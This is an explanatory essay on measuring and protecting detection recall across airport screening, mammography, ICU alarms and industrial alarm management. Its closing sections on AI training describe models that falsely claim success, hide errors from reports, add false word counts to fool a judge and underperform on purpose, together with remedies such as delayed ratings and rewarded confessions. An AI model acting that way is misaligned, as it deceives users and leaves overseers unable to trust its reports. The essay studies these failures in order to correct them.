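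Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a version that divides cases into groups and, within each group, favours those more likely to be errors. On a company dataset of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%, it was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling with 500 reviews, and 4.5 times as efficient with 2,500. A method that is four times as efficient needs about a quarter as many reviews for the same accuracy. These errors included false alarms, so the saving for misses alone could differ. The scores also have to be a reasonable guide to which cases are errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring cases by score without grouping them did slightly worse than random sampling.

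### Misses that come to light later

Some misses become known without a review. Breast screening programmes, for example, count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The count covers everyone screened, so nobody has to re-examine thousands of clear mammograms.

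The interval cancer rate only approximates the number of missed cancers, because some interval cancers grew after the screening, and a slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooked may not appear until the next round. It would also take years to measure the full effect of raising a programme's threshold.

### Planted tests

Organisations can measure detection faster by creating test events. Many airports insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' belongings and record whether the screener notices. These tests give screeners regular feedback on misses, which they would otherwise almost never get. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

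Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners detected 88% of the planted items. With 300 tests, the margin of error for such a rate is about 4 percentage points, so testing with planted items requires far fewer cases than a random review.

The weakness is that people may recognise a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 test images. About a third of the images had a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images that showed the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. If screeners had caught every unrealistic item, their detection rate for the realistic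 ones would have been about 82%. The published rate may therefore be too high, but probably not by much, and using bags instead of trays would remove most of the problem.

Planted tests measure recall only for the kinds of event that testers know about, so a larger gap could come from threats that nobody thought to put in the image library. The tests also take up operators' time, and an operator who expects them may assume that a real alarm is a test.

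Planted tests can also measure end-to-end recall. For example, a company could stage a harmless break-in on its own network and check whether the software raised an alarm and whether an analyst acted on it.

### A minimum recall

Once an organisation can measure recall, it can set a minimum before trying to reduce false alarms. Neyman–Pearson classification does this by capping the rate of the more serious error, here missed failures, and then making the rate of false alarms as low as possible. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), weighting errors by severity instead requires people to know how severe each type is, and does not guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level. A minimum recall is therefore useful when people cannot agree on how bad a miss is.

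Suppose the system must detect at least 95% of events. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that choosing a threshold that catches 95% of known events fails to keep the error below its cap. With 500 known events, a threshold that misses exactly 25 of them will have a true miss rate above 5% more than half the time.

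The paper's solution is to leave a safety margin. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the formula. Applied to misses, it says that if a threshold misses *r* of *n* events that the developers kept aside for this purpose, the chance that its true miss rate exceeds α is at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r*.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* events from *n*. If the threshold misses none of the events, the formula reduces to (1 − α)^*n*. For a 5% cap on misses (α = 0.05), its value first falls below 5% when *n* is 59, so a developer needs at least 59 real events to guarantee 95% recall with 95% confidence.

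The guarantee can be expensive when events are scarce. The table shows what it would cost with the detector from the running example.

| Real events kept aside | Misses allowed among them | Typical false alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 230,000 |
| 500 | 16 | 120,000 |
| Unlimited | 5% | 88,000 |

With only 59 events, the threshold has to be low enough to catch the least obvious of them, so a single odd case can lower it enough to cause tens of thousands of false alarms. Operators might then start to ignore the detector, and end-to-end recall could fall even though the detector met its target.

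The known events must also come from somewhere other than the detector's own alarms. If developers used only events flagged at the 9.1% threshold, they could set a new threshold that kept 95% of those and believe they had met the minimum, when the detector would catch only about 462 of the 1,000 events. Wrong labels can cause the opposite problem, more false alarms than necessary. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites a finding that the method becomes too cautious when some labels are wrong.

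Developers can limit either false alarms or missed detections, and their choice affects which error increases when conditions get worse. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) used the same approach to limit false alarms in a system that listens for cars hidden around a corner. It detected 88% of approaching cars, with 42% fewer false alarms than a comparison system that detected the same share. However, an earlier version of the comparison system had detected all of them, with more than three times as many false alarms as the new system. When the listening car was moving, its own noise made the task harder, and the new system's recall dropped to 29%. If the system had a minimum recall instead of a limit on false alarms, worse conditions would lead to extra false alarms, which people would notice, rather than missed cars.

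### Scores that count a miss more heavily

Developers can also change the score they use to choose between detectors. The 2015 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to remove false alarms from intensive care heart monitors, counted each suppressed true alarm as five errors and each false alarm let through as one. With those weights, an entry should have kept any alarm with at least a one in six chance of being true.

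*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners of a contest to reduce false alarms suppressed 88% of them, along with 8% of true alarms. The alarms were for conditions such as a stopped heart, so losing 8% of the true ones would be hard to accept on a ward. The scoring gave each suppressed true alarm a weight of five, which was probably too low for a condition that can kill within minutes.

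Waiting helped more. According to *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, the competition had a second category with recordings that were 30 seconds longer, where the winners suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. However, the wait delays treatment of a real emergency by half a minute.

All the recordings came from cases in which the bedside monitor had sounded an alarm, so the score could not reflect emergencies that the monitor had missed. A team could have won with software that detected none of them.

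### Rules for changing alarms

Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites have formal rules on who may silence an alarm. The best-known rules are in ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it into an international standard, IEC 62682.

Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains that the rules let an operator "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a set time, after which it returns. The control system must display a list of all shelved alarms. Permanent changes, such as a new limit, need review and approval. The plant keeps a record of why each alarm exists and what could happen if nobody responds, and staff should regularly compare the settings in use with the approved ones. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) also covers records of shelved alarms, unauthorised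 suppression and audits. The IEC standard does not prescribe a specific procedure for approving changes, according to GlobalSpec's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), so a plant could comply with a fairly weak review.

US law goes further for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids. Under eCFR's *Control room management*, companies must identify each month which safety points have had alarms inhibited or produced false alarms. They must also check alarm settings at least every 15 months and correct any problems they find.

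Rules like these might have led someone to restore the altitude warning at Guam before the crash, because a time limit or a monthly list would have forced a review of the temporary setting. The reviewer would still have needed to understand the danger, since a busy manager could have kept approving the same setting every month.

Good evidence shows that alarm management reduces the number of alarms. Siemens cites a study in which short delays and other changes cut operators' alarm load by 45% to 90%. The oil industry magazine E&P describes an offshore platform that reduced its configured alarms from 4,397 to 2,554. High-priority alarms fell from about 2,100 (48% of the total) to about 200 (8%).

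Neither source reports whether operators missed more or fewer dangerous events. The performance targets that Siemens lists from ISA-18.2 don't measure this either. They cover alarms per hour, floods of alarms, alarms that flicker on and off, and similar problems, so a plant could meet them all by turning alarms off. Protecting recall therefore depends on the requirement to justify each change, and on the quality of the reviewers.

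### Better detectors

Reviews and minimum standards can reveal or limit lost detections, but they don't make a detector better at telling real events from harmless ones. If that ability can be improved, false alarms can fall without an increase in misses.

One way to limit lost detections is to give the detector information it doesn't currently use. A low-flow alarm is useless when the pump is switched off, so a control system can silence it then and leave it active the rest of the time. Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Applying alarm management*, give the example of a hot-water system that normally runs at 70°C and heats to 85°C each night to kill germs. Its low-temperature alarm sounds below 65°C in normal operation and below 80°C during the nightly cleaning. If the limit were always 65°C, the alarm would miss a cleaning that failed at 75°C, and raising the limit to 80°C at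 all times would make it sound all day. Alford and colleagues warn that such alarms take time and money to build and make the system more complex, so they recommend them only where simpler fixes are not enough.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because researchers measured misses as well as false alarms. Gommers and colleagues report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

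The evidence that fewer women were harmed is less certain. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial established only that the rate with AI was no worse. Most of the rise in recall came from finding more cancers at screening; the change in interval cancers alone would have raised recall to about 76%. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause symptoms. Even so, the trial shows that people can do less work without missing more cancers, provided the detector improves.

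### Training AI models to report failures

An AI model trained on human approval needs a different remedy, because its developers can change what the training rewards. They could, for example, delay the rating. If customers rated a flight-booking assistant after arriving at the airport, falsely claiming to have booked a flight would no longer earn it a good rating.

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates them. People or AI judges rate the model's advice only after seeing what would probably happen if the user followed it. In three kinds of advice task and in experiments with people, models trained this way were considerably more useful to users than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on the quality of the simulation, and the paper notes that a simple one may not capture long chains of cause and effect.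 The method would also miss a problem that stays hidden, such as a faulty backup that nobody tries to restore.

Developers can also show raters more of what the model did. With a complete record of its commands, a rater can see an error message that the model left out of its report, but reading a log that may run to thousands of lines takes time. Lang and colleagues examined whether a training program could instead correct for what raters can't see. If the developers know what raters believe about the hidden events, such a correction can sometimes recover the raters' true preferences completely, and it improved results in small experiments. In other realistic cases, the ratings fit several sets of preferences, and no correction can determine which is right. Developers would also have to find out what raters believe, which is difficult.

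OpenAI has tested directly rewarding a model for admitting failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request and then writes a separate "confession", which lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. Another AI model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

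This judge can also be fooled, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a false denial would fool the judge half the time. An honest admission then earns more reward on average if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model explains exactly what it did wrong.

One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to add false word counts to them. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers. But the model's confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%, even though the same judge had rewarded them.

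In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, the trained model was more likely to admit what it had done. When it had done nothing wrong, it was about as likely to confess as before, so it had not learned to confess to everything. Results varied, and on a test of deliberate underperformance the trained model seemed to do worse. Barak and colleagues attribute this mostly to borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason.

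Confessions are less reliable when a model fails because it is confused. They are therefore better suited to detecting concealment than unnoticed mistakes, and would probably reveal few of the failures missed by the coding agents that overlooked 95% of their earlier failures. A model may also leave out a problem that the confession format does not cover.

The judge does not need a set of correct answers, so developers could reward confessions throughout a model's training. This could be important because, in the experiment on small models, a learned habit of admitting failure was unstable once further training rewarded only success. As of January 2026, Barak and colleagues had not yet tested confessions on that scale.
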